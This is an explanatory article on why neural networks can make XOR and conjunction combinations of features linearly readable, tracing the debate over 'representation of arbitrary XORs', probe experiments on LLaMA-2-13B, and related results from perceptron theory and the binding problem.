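# Exponentially many boolean feature combinations in neural networks and why most of them are never learned

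## What it means for a network to have a feature or a combination of features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. No one specifies what the intermediate numbers represent, so interpretability researchers examine trained networks to find out. Many of these numbers track properties of the input, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. A network that tracks both properties could also track the combination "in French and mentions a dog", and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties. Explaining why networks learn so few of them first requires defining what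 it means for a network to have a property or a combination of properties.

### Activations, features and probes

A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one input. Together they form a vector with d dimensions, where d, the layer's width, is the number of activations. In language models, d is typically in the thousands. A feature is a property of the input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function that gives each text a value. This value depends only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any network tracks it. A basic feature is a yes-or-no property that the network tracks in its own right, with the value 1 for true and 0 for false. N is the number of basic features.

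According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network tracks features by giving each one a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

activation vector = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The directions for "discusses tennis", "mentions Rafael Nadal" and "describes an event in England" would all enter the sum, while the direction for "mentions cats" would be multiplied by zero. Features also differ in salience, which is how much the activations vary along a feature's direction across inputs.

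To test whether a layer carries a feature, researchers train a linear probe. They collect activations for many labeled inputs and fit a weight for each activation, plus a threshold. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds the threshold. This divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a straight line. Garg and colleagues trace the method to Alain and Bengio, who found in 2016 that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of cats or dogs more easily from deeper layers of vision networks. Researchers use linear probes because a neuron in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can pick up in a single step whatever a linear probe can read.

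The weights of a good probe can point in a different direction from the feature it reads. Suppose that "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A probe for "cat" with weights (1, 0) also outputs 1 for a happy text without a cat, an error called interference. A probe with weights (1, −1) avoids this error because it outputs 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Weights (0, 1) do the reverse, so both features can be read perfectly even though their directions overlap.

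### Sparse features and superposition

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition relies on sparse features, meaning that only a few of them are true on any one input. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, treat sparsity as an empirical observation on which the whole superposition hypothesis rests. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, also assume sparsity for their theorems, but consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

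The smallest example stores two features in one number. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the first feature minus the second. A value of 1 then means that only the first is true, −1 that only the second is, and 0 that neither is. The code fails when both are true, because the value is also 0. If each feature is true on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are true on one input in 10,000. The decoder has to be nonlinear, treating positive and negative values separately. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A poor score for a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

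Logic alone does not determine which features are basic. If c is the XOR of a and b, then b is also the XOR of a and c, so either pair could serve as the starting point. Peng and colleagues use economy of description to decide. For example, a person who always saw a tree beside a sidewalk might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would need a clumsy correction to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" describe a varied world with fewer parts. Peng and colleagues prove that the most economical set of features is unique if the linear representation hypothesis holds and the inputs contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations.

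Experiments give some reason to doubt that real networks satisfy those conditions. The usual tool for finding features without labels is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn different features. However, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on two large embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger size, up to 131,072. This is good evidence that many directions belong to the model and are not artifacts of the tool, but the status of the remaining 30% or so is unclear.

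### Two features in a plane

A combination is a boolean function of two or more basic features, and its order, k, is the number of features it uses. A conjunction, or AND, is true only when all its features are true. An XOR, or parity, is true when an odd number of its features are true. For two features, XOR means "one or the other but not both".

| a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
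| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a is plotted on the horizontal axis of a plane and b on the vertical axis, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square. The line a + b = 1.5 separates (1, 1), the only input where AND is true, from the other three. The line a + b = 0.5 does the same for OR by separating (0, 0), the only input where OR is false. A network that represents a and b in this way needs no further computation to make AND or OR readable.

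No line separates XOR's true corners, which lie diagonally opposite each other, from its false ones. A linear probe's total changes by a fixed amount when a switches from 0 to 1, whatever b is, so its totals at (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same number as its totals at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But a probe for XOR would need the totals at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to be above the threshold and the other two not to be, which would make the sums unequal.

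Two features have 16 boolean functions. Two are constants, and four are a, b and their negations. Four are true for only one combination of feature values (AND and its variants with negated features), and four are true for three combinations (OR and its variants). A linear probe can read these 14 functions but not XOR or its negation. No arrangement of the four combinations as points in a plane makes all 16 readable, because by Radon's theorem any four points in a plane can be split into two groups that no line separates. A layout that makes XOR readable therefore makes some other function unreadable. The readable share shrinks quickly with more features, to 104 of the 256 functions of three features and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four.

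XOR is "OR but not AND", and a probe can read OR and AND individually but can't combine them to get XOR. It reads both from the same quantity, a + b, with different thresholds, so the plane contains no separate number for AND that the probe could subtract.

### What a third coordinate adds

Suppose the layer has a third coordinate that carries the value of XOR. The four inputs are now at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A plane can separate any one corner from the other three, or any two from the other two, so all 16 functions become readable.

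A coordinate for AND would have done equally well. With values of 0 and 1, the product ab is the AND of a and b, and the two combinations obey the identity

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

For boolean a and b, a XOR b = a + b − 2ab. When both are 1, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and otherwise ab is 0, which leaves a + b. Rearranging gives ab, which is a AND b, as (a + b − (a XOR b))/2. So if a and b are already readable, an independent direction for either XOR or AND makes the other readable too. Finding XOR with a probe therefore doesn't show which of the two the network built.

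How well such a probe works in practice depends on salience. If the network writes ab along its direction with a strength of only 0.01, the probe has to multiply that coordinate by −200 to obtain −2ab, and it multiplies any noise there by the same factor. The identity also becomes more demanding at higher orders. For three features,

a XOR b XOR c = a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc

so directions for the three pairwise ANDs are not enough, and the layer needs something that carries the three-way product as well.

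Sparse features make XOR hard to tell from OR, because the two differ only when both features are true. If each feature is independently true on 1% of inputs, a probe that has learned OR gives the right answer for XOR on 99.99% of them. Even if each is true half the time, OR agrees with XOR on 75% of inputs. An XOR probe's accuracy therefore means little without knowing how often each combination of feature values occurs in the test inputs.

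### When a conjunction is not free

The square has only four points because each feature takes exactly two values. Real activations scatter around these points, and AND stays linearly readable without being computed separately only if they do not scatter too far. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks found readable XORs of unrelated features, which prompted much of the later work. He called a feature linearly represented if an accurate linear probe for it exists, and assumed that if two features are linearly represented, so are their AND and OR. This assumption fails for features that are thresholds on a continuous quantity.

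Hänni and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features are each perfectly linearly readable but their conjunction is not. The activations fill a square from −1 to 1 on each axis. The first feature is "the first coordinate is above zero" and the second is "the second coordinate is above zero". The points (−0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, −0.1) both lie outside the conjunction, but the point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.4), lies inside it. Any line that has the first two points on the same side also has the third on that side.

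They also state that even another layer of neurons could not make this AND linearly separable. This is too strong, because three neurons can compute the smaller of the two coordinates, which is positive exactly when both features are true. Their argument from the limited steepness of a layer does show that no layer can leave a clear gap between true and false when inputs lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. They therefore prefer a stricter definition, under which a linear readout must come within a small error ε of 0 or 1 on every input. If ε is below 1/4, the sum of two readouts is below 1.5 whenever either feature is false and above 1.5 when both are true, so AND is again linearly separable without another layer.

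### Readable, computed and used

A combination is readable if a probe can decode it from the activations, computed if the network's nonlinear steps made it decodable, and used if later layers depend on it. An example from Işık's Stanford slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, helps distinguish these claims. Let a be "first name Michael" and b be "last name Jordan", so that their conjunction is "is Michael Jordan".

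A probe can read the conjunction before the network does anything with the two features, by adding a and b and checking whether the total exceeds 1.5. Michael Phelps and Barbara Jordan each score 1, and Michael Jordan scores 2. At this point the network has not computed the conjunction. Suppose a neuron then takes a + b − 1 and replaces negative results with zero, a common nonlinear step known as ReLU. Hänni and colleagues note that its output is exactly the AND of the two features. The network has now computed the conjunction and represents it with a number separate from a and b. If the next set of weights uses that number to promote "plays basketball", the network also uses the conjunction.

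If a and b are still available, a probe can also decode their XOR, "named Michael or Jordan, but not both", by subtracting twice the same neuron's output from a + b. The network's own nonlinear step made this XOR decodable, so it counts as computed, even though no later step needs it.

To establish that a network uses a piece of information, researchers must remove or alter it and check whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a clear example in small networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, a distance and the bracket on top of the stack, which is the most recent one still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top bracket made performance collapse.

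In vision networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read accurate counts from the final layer's activations at object positions, but these activations had no causal influence on the answer. The middle layers' activations at those positions did influence the answer, but were only weakly decodable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe may also succeed by memorising which words carry which label. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and check how well the probe learns them.

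The results of erasing a direction are harder to interpret for combinations of features, because XOR and AND can share a direction. Erasing the direction that an XOR probe uses may also damage an AND that the network depends on, and the drop in performance would look like evidence that the network uses the XOR.

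## The counting argument and its premises

### How the number of combinations grows

A combination of order k begins with a choice of k features out of N. The number of possible choices is

C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!)

which equals N(N − 1)/2 for pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 for triples. Each choice gives exactly one XOR. Over all orders together there are 2^N choices, because each feature is either in or out. One of these is empty and N contain a single feature, so there are 2^N − N − 1 XORs of two or more features.

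Conjunctions are more numerous because they can also require a feature to be false, as in "in French and does not mention a dog". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each of the N features, so there are 3^N of them. This total includes the empty conjunction, which is always true, and 2N conjunctions that involve only one feature. There are even more boolean functions, 2^(2^N), because each function assigns true or false to every one of the 2^N possible inputs.

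| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 30 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1 | 3 | 435 | 499,500 |
| Triples | 0 | 1 | 4,060 | 166,167,000 |
| XORs of two or more features | 1 | 4 | 1,073,741,793 | about 10^301 |
| Conjunctions | 9 | 27 | about 2 × 10^14 | about 10^477 |
| Boolean functions | 16 | 256 | a number with 323 million digits | 2 to the power of about 10^301 |

The number of XORs of a fixed order grows only polynomially with the number of features, N. Doubling N multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight, so a network that computed every pair and triple but no higher orders would compute many combinations, but not exponentially many. The total number of XORs roughly doubles with each added feature, and nearly all of this growth comes from high orders. At N = 30, pairs and triples account for 4,495 of more than a billion XORs, and the most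 common order is 15. At N = 1,000, over 99% of XORs involve between 450 and 550 features.

Even pairwise XORs are numerous compared with the width of a layer. LLaMA-2-13B, the language model that Marks examined, has layers of 5,120 activations. If every feature and every XOR needed its own perpendicular direction, such a layer could fit 12 basic features with all their XORs (4,095 directions), but not 13 (8,191). With only pairwise XORs, it could fit 100 basic features (5,050 directions). Superposition relaxes these limits, but not enough to fit every XOR of a large number of features.

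### Perceptrons and the binding problem

Researchers worried about these numbers long before language models existed. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) studied the perceptron, an early pattern-recognition machine that adds up weighted evidence from many small detectors and compares the total with a threshold. Its input is a figure on a grid of squares, each filled or empty, so the squares serve as the basic features. They defined the order of a pattern as the smallest k for which a perceptron can recognize it using detectors that each depend on no more than k squares.

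In Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, the "order" of a combination is the number of squares that at least one detector must look at for a probe to compute it, which can differ from the number of features in the combination. A conjunction of ten squares has order 1, because a probe can count how many of the ten are filled using detectors that each look at one square. An XOR of two squares has order 2. For the XOR of all the squares, Minsky and Papert proved that at least one detector has to look at the entire grid.

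They also proved that a weighted sum of conjunctions can express any boolean function, as a + b − 2ab does for XOR. But the XOR of all n squares needs every possible conjunction of them, and the weights grow exponentially with the size of the conjunction. The formula for three features has weights of 1, −2 and 4, and for 30 features the largest weight is about 537 million in magnitude. By their estimate, storing the weights takes twice as much memory as listing every figure with an even number of filled squares. Functions that need only small conjunctions can still need many of them. Recognizing the outline of a circle needs only detectors that look at four squares each, but the number of detectors grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of squares, reaching on the order of 25 billion for a 20 by 20 grid.

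These results apply to a machine with one layer of fixed detectors. A deeper network can compute the XOR of 1,000 features with a chain of 999 two-way XORs, each using two ReLU neurons. A single high-order XOR therefore takes relatively few neurons, and the counting argument is an argument only against a network that computes all such XORs, or a large share of them.

Neuroscientists encountered the same numbers in the binding problem, the question of how a brain keeps track of which features belong to the same object. Von der Malsburg's *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* uses an example from Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, with four neurons. One responds to a triangle, one to a square, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. All four fire whether the triangle is above the square or below it. A fifth neuron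 that takes the AND of "square" and "upper" would also fire in both cases, because the AND is true whenever both features are present, even if they belong to different objects.

Four dedicated neurons, one for each pairing of shape and position, would solve this small problem if they received information about individual objects. Von der Malsburg rejected dedicated cells as a general solution because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons. He proposed that neurons signal that they belong together by firing at the same time. A brain could then form any group as needed, but the groups would have to take turns, so only a few would fit into a fraction of a second. He suggested that the brain might rely on this slow method in unfamiliar situations and later build dedicated circuits only for the groupings that prove useful.

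O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, replied that the objection assumes a separate neuron for every conjunction of features. In their example, two objects differ in both color and shape, with three possible colors and three possible shapes. Six units, one for each color and shape, cannot distinguish a red square and green circle from a red circle and green square. Adding one unit that responds to a well-chosen mixture of conjunctions is enough to distinguish all 18 possible arrangements.

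They also trained a network with 200 hidden units on scenes of two objects in a 4 × 4 grid. It had to answer questions about what an object was, where it was and how it was positioned relative to the other object. After training on about a quarter of the 62,400 possible inputs, the network was right about 95% of the time on familiar objects in new locations. Many of its hidden units responded to conjunctions of a few object, location and relationship features.

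This is a good answer to the claim that binding requires one neuron per conjunction, but telling inputs apart is much easier than making every combination readable. Sixteen yes-or-no units can give each of the 62,400 inputs its own code, because 2^16 is 65,536. A linear probe on those units could still read the answers to only a tiny fraction of the possible yes-or-no questions about the inputs. O'Reilly and Busby's network needed to answer four kinds of question, and it learned conjunctions that were useful for answering them.

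### Marks's argument

Pointing out that neurons can jointly represent features does not answer Marks's argument, because he counted directions, not neurons. His argument grew out of a dispute over a method for finding, without labeled examples, which statements a language model treats as true. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that the models involved represent the XOR of two features along with the features themselves. This third dimension would make every boolean function of the pair readable, which could be useful to later layers. Shah did not claim that this happens for every pair, and noted that the third dimension might sometimes not be worth adding.

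Marks thought the claim was absurd and ran his experiments to refute it, but they supported Shah. He named the general claim RAX, for "representation of arbitrary XORs". In its strongest form, RAX covers any two features that a model represents. His argument about what would follow has five steps:

1. The network represents N basic features.
2. If it represents two features, it also represents their XOR (RAX).
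3. An XOR that the network represents is itself a feature to which RAX applies (the closure premise).
4. The network therefore represents all 2^N − N − 1 XORs of two or more basic features.
5. Each XOR takes up some of the network's capacity, so the network spends exponentially more capacity than its N basic features suggest.

With three basic features a, b and c, RAX gives a XOR b, a XOR c and b XOR c. Because b XOR c is then a feature too, RAX also applies to a and b XOR c, which gives a XOR b XOR c. The network then represents seven features. A fourth basic feature, d, adds itself and its XOR with each of the seven, for a total of 15. Each new basic feature doubles the total and adds one, so N basic features give 2^N − 1 features in total, including the basic ones.

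The number of layers barely limits this process. Marks imagined a network that computes "has positive sentiment" and "relates to soccer" in one layer and their XOR in the next. If every layer applied RAX to the previous layer's results, the highest order would double each time, from 2 to 4 to 8. Ten such layers would reach order 1,024, enough for the XOR of 1,000 features.

Whether a model represents only pairwise XORs or all XORs matters to anyone who uses probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "this statement is true" on texts in which 30 other features are always false. On these texts, "true" has the same value as its XOR with any selection of the 30. If the model represents only pairwise XORs, 31 features fit the training data equally well ("true" itself and its XOR with each of the others). If it represents all XORs, 2^30 features do, which is over a billion. Marks thought researchers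 could perhaps cope with a limited set of misleading features, such as "true according to Alice", but had no hope if the set included arbitrary boolean functions.

### Does "represented" mean readable or used?

Marks used "represents" to mean only that an accurate probe exists. He acknowledged that this was weaker than his usual standard, which also requires the model to use the probe's direction. His experiments support RAX only in the weaker sense, so the argument has to keep that meaning throughout. Its conclusion is then that probes could decode exponentially many XORs, which would still be remarkable but would not mean that the model actively tracks them.

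The weaker meaning also depends on the test data. If a model has a direction for one property, and a second property coincides with it on every test text, then by Marks's definition the model represents both, even if it has no direction for the second. Similarly, a XOR b may be readable only because some feature the model tracks has the same value as a AND b on those texts.

The word "accurate" raises a further difficulty, because the argument applies RAX repeatedly and small errors accumulate. If a network combines features that it reads with independent errors of 1% each, the XOR of two of them is right about 98% of the time, the XOR of 30 about 77%, and the XOR of 100 about 57%, which is barely better than chance. RAX could therefore hold to a good approximation at every step and still not lead to readable high-order XORs. The argument works only if each XOR can be read about as accurately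 as the features it combines.

### Does RAX apply to its own results?

The exponential growth comes from the closure premise. Without it, RAX applies only to basic features, and 30 basic features yield 435 pairwise XORs instead of about a billion. Evidence that a model represents XORs of basic features is not necessarily evidence that it represents XORs of XORs.

Minsky and Papert proved that no weighted sum of detectors yields the XOR of all the features, even if the detectors supply the XOR of every smaller selection. Suppose a layer has exact coordinates for three features a, b and c and for their three pairwise XORs. Of the eight possible inputs, a XOR b XOR c is true on four and false on four, and each of the six coordinates equals 1 on exactly two inputs from each group. Any linear probe's outputs therefore have the same sum over both groups, so they cannot all be above the threshold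 for the true inputs and all below it for the false ones. A layer can thus represent every pairwise XOR without representing the XOR of all three features, which takes another nonlinear step to produce.

In simpler cases too, a rule about readability can fail when applied to its own results. One example is the rule that if two features are readable, so are their AND and OR. Suppose a layer has only the four coordinates a, b, c and d. A probe can read a AND b, and another can read c AND d, but no probe can read "a AND b, or c AND d". The proof is the same as for XOR, because the two true inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same sum as the two false inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Minsky and Papert give a stronger example, in which the figure is spread over three regions of a grid. "More filled squares in region A than in region C" and "more in region B than in region C" each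 have order 1, but the order of their conjunction grows without limit as the grid gets larger.

### Do XORs use up capacity?

Marks named two ways to resist his conclusion. One is to deny that the XORs use extra capacity, since they might be side effects of computations the network performs for other reasons, much as AND is readable without a direction of its own. The other is to deny that RAX extends to higher orders, in which case the network would somehow compute a XOR b and a XOR c but not a XOR b XOR c.

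XORs of pairs could plausibly be free, since a network that computes a AND b for some other purpose also makes a XOR b readable. High-order XORs would be free only if the network performed a vast number of computations involving dozens or hundreds of features for other reasons. Even then, researchers training a probe would face the same billion candidates. Marks made a similar point about pairs, saying that a readable XOR has the same practical consequences whether or not it is a by-product of other computation.

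Shah thought it possible that XORs use no extra capacity, but more likely that networks have pairwise XORs and few of higher order. That would leave about N²/2 XORs instead of 2^N. He offered two explanations. If XORs are side effects, they may weaken as their order rises, which is his decay postulate. If training selects XORs because they lower the loss, those of three or more features would rarely be useful enough for the network to develop them.

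### Why stopping at pairs needs a reason

Marks objected that the pairs he had tested already looked useless. One was the XOR of "the statement begins with the name Alice" and "the statement contains the word not". Another combined the presence of the words "true" and "banana". If networks compute only useful XORs, these pairs should be missing too, so uselessness can't be the whole reason triples are missing.

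Marks saw one way the usefulness explanation could still hold. A network's early layers might not have enough information to determine which XORs later layers will need, so they might compute many in advance. Training would then have selected a general procedure for computing XORs instead of particular XORs. But the explanation would also have to account for why the procedure stops at pairs. He suspected that the network would have to record which directions are basic so that it could leave out XORs of XORs.

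He also sketched a procedure that stops by itself. An early layer computes XORs of simple facts about which words occur in the text, and because this happens only once, the results are never used as inputs to further XORs. This would account for the XOR of "Alice" and "not". It would not necessarily account for the XOR of "Alice" and the truth of the statement, which his probes could also read, because truth is not a fact about individual words.

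Another participant in the discussion proposed that networks form more combinations from their most salient features than from the rest. If a network combined only its 50 most salient features, it would have 1,225 pairwise XORs. This limits the total only if the XORs are not salient enough to join the group themselves. Under the closure premise, even 50 features lead to about 10^15 XORs.

Shah replied that it is hard to judge what helps a model predict the next word. The word "not" reverses the truth of a statement, so a model may handle negation by taking the XOR of other features with "contains not". It might do this for all sorts of features and use only some of the results. This would produce XORs that look useless, such as the one with "Alice", without producing any of higher order. Repeating the step adds no new XORs, because taking the XOR with "not" a second time restores the original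 feature, so 29 other features yield only 29 XORs.

Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis for "not", but it does not explain the XOR of "true" and "banana". Shah explained XORs like that one as side effects. He expected usefulness to account for the XORs that are as salient as basic features, and side effects to account for the rest. He also thought the network did not need to record which features are basic, because either larger weights for the more useful features or greater interference among the less useful ones would be enough to set them apart. Marks was willing to call such a difference in weights a form of tracking, and both saw it as a possible way to identify basic features from a model's internals.

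Shah's reply meets the objection, but it means that usefulness and side effects must explain different things. Usefulness can explain why a model has certain XORs, including some that look pointless at first, but not why it would have the XOR of "true" and "banana" and lack the XOR of "true", "banana" and a third unrelated feature, since neither seems to help with prediction. If real models show that pattern, the explanation must be that side effects weaken as more features are combined. Shah considered such a decline natural but did not measure it.

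## XORs of unrelated features in language models

### How a distractor word revealed an XOR

The truth-finding method that Marks and Shah were arguing about is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). A researcher turns each question into a pair of texts that differ only in the answer. For a movie review, one text ends by calling the review positive and the other by calling it negative. The researcher then trains a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true, and chooses its weights to minimize

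(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. CCS was based on the expectation that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that, for any yes-or-no property h of the question, a probe that outputs h for the first text and 1 − h for the second has a loss of exactly zero. To see whether this matters in practice, they randomly chose "Banana" or "Shed" for each review and added that word to the end of both texts in the pair. They then trained 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, on activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on the review's sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, while a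 substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

A linear probe that does this receives one text at a time, and its output for "Banana" has to flip depending on whether the text calls the review positive or negative. Its output is therefore the XOR of "ends with Banana" and "calls the review negative", so this XOR must be linearly readable from the activations.

CCS also rules out a simpler explanation. Before training, it subtracts from each activation vector the average for all texts with the same answer. If the activations were only a sum of a direction for the added word and a direction for the answer, the subtraction would remove the answer and leave two identical vectors for each pair, and no probe can give identical vectors opposite outputs. A coordinate for the XOR remains after the subtraction. It equals 1 on half of the texts with each answer, so its average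 is 0.5 in both groups, and subtracting that average leaves 0.5 for one text of each pair and −0.5 for the other.

Shah, a coauthor of the paper, gave this explanation when Marks questioned the result. He added that CCS depends on an XOR even when it works as intended. A statement such as "this review is positive" is true when the stated answer matches the review's sentiment, so its truth is the negation of the XOR of the two.

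Marks had never understood how CCS could succeed on small models that seemed unable to follow its prompts, and he later thought that readable XORs might explain it. If such a model makes the XOR of "contains the word great" and "calls the review positive" readable, a probe can guess fairly well whether the answer is right using only facts about which words occur in the text.

### Marks's experiment

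Marks considered the CCS datasets poor and built his test from simpler statements about where cities are. He used about 1,500 of these and about 1,500 negated versions containing "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave him three features to track.

| Statement | Alice | not | true | Alice XOR not | not XOR true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
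| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and collected the layer 14 activations at the final period. Every statement ends in a period, so the probes could not rely on differences in the token at that position. He trained the probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%.

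The probes for XORs reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks cared most about the pair "Alice" and "not", whose XOR looked useless to him. The XOR of "not" and "true" is less arbitrary. As the last column of the table shows, it equals 1 when the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A model needs to know whether the city is in that country to judge the statement.

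Each of the four combinations of the two features makes up a quarter of the data. Without an XOR direction, a linear probe could therefore reach at most 75% accuracy here, for example by learning the OR of "Alice" and "not", which differs from their XOR only when both are present. Accuracy close to 100% requires something beyond the two features.

Marks also ran a variant that removes this 75% shortcut. He subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the other statements using their own average, much as CCS does. No linear probe could then detect "not" well. If the layer had contained only the two separate features, the activations of negated and other statements would have coincided, and a probe for "Alice XOR not" would have scored 50%. Instead, probes could still detect "Alice XOR not" and "not XOR true"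 with good accuracy.

The XOR was much less salient than its parts. Marks computed the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared along the first component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward.

He found readable XORs in two other setups. In one, he moved "Alice" or "Bob" to the end of the statement and read the activations at that word. In the other, he took random text generated by a LLaMA model and added "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

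### A network with shuffled weights

A large network might make XORs readable just by applying many nonlinear steps to its inputs, regardless of what it has learned. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each of LLaMA-2-13B's parameter arrays, which erases what the model learned but preserves basic statistics of the weights. In the shuffled network, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because a given word always enters the network as the same vector. The probe for their XOR did not beat 75% accuracy.

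This result counts against the idea that any network with this architecture produces XORs that probes can read, although other kinds of random networks do produce them under some conditions. It does not show that the trained model computes XORs because they are useful in themselves. One reader argued that training favors representations from which many different questions can be answered in few further steps, and that there is no reason to expect such representations in a shuffled network. On this view, XOR probes should be less accurate in earlier layers, where the model has had fewer steps to build such a representation.

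Some probes on the shuffled network scored below 50%, worse than guessing, because of how Marks split a small dataset. With about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, a probe can fit almost any labels, including accidental patterns. When a balanced group of statements is split unevenly, the training and test sets always have opposite imbalances. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If two false ones end up in the test set, the training set has five true ones and three false ones. The probe learns to associate "India" with "true" and gets both test statements wrong.

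Pairing statements with their negations could add to this effect. If a statement is in the training set and its negation is in the test set, a probe that memorizes the city and country gives both the same answer, although one is true and the other false. The value of "Alice XOR not" also differs between a statement and its negation, so this flaw cannot explain the high accuracy of that probe. It could have helped the probe for "not XOR true", which has the same value for both.

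Marks then repeated the test with 10,000 texts to check that the scores far below 50% would disappear. Each text consisted of randomly generated text, a likely or unlikely next word, "true" or "false", and "banana" or "shed". He treated this only as a sanity check. Probes did surprisingly badly even on "true" versus "false", which he attributed to reading the activations one word later. He thought a better test would use features that are clearly readable but do not depend on single words.

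### Weaker results in other models

Two attempts to find XORs in other models were less successful. In one, a researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each of 100,000 Amazon reviews and used probes on an unnamed internal model. Probes classified the name and the review's sentiment with at least 90% accuracy each, but the best accuracy for their XOR at any layer was 75%. The researcher called the result preliminary and reported low confidence in it.

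A score of 75% here may still reflect a faint XOR signal, because the 75% baseline assumes that a probe can read both features perfectly. If it reads the name perfectly but sentiment with only 90% accuracy, the best it can do without an XOR direction is 90% on one half of the data and 50% on the other, or 70% overall. Even so, 75% is far below the nearly perfect accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B.

The other attempt used Pythia-70m, a language model with only 70 million parameters and public snapshots from its training. Its XOR probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer, at training step 16,000.

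These models differ from LLaMA-2-13B in size and training, and the Amazon reviews are longer and more varied than statements about cities. Another reader suspected that Marks's results depended on his short, uniform texts. The evidence is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but it rules out the strongest form of RAX, in which the XOR of any two readable features is about as readable as the features themselves.

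### Why probes still work on new data

Marks had doubted RAX mainly because probes often keep working on data unlike their training data. Suppose he trains a probe for a on texts where b is always false. On these texts, a XOR b equals a, so the directions for a and a XOR b predict the labels equally well and the probe uses both. On texts where b is true, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two directions give opposite predictions.

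A small calculation shows what happens. Let the directions for a and a XOR b be perpendicular. Moving from false to true changes the activations by r along the direction for a and by 1 along the direction for the XOR, so a is r times as salient. The best separating direction on the training data then has weights r and 1, which gives these outputs:

- b false: 0 when a is false, r² + 1 when a is true
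- b true: 1 when a is false, r² when a is true

The threshold lies halfway between the training outputs, at (r² + 1)/2, which is also halfway between the other two outputs. The gap between the outputs for "a is true" and "a is false" shrinks from r² + 1 to r² − 1. If a and the XOR are equally salient, the gap vanishes and the probe scores 50%. If a is more salient, the probe classifies every noise-free input correctly, but with a smaller margin. The accuracies below assume random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction.

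| Salience ratio r | Gap, b false | Gap, b true | Accuracy, b false | Accuracy, b true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 2.21 | 0.21 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.25 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

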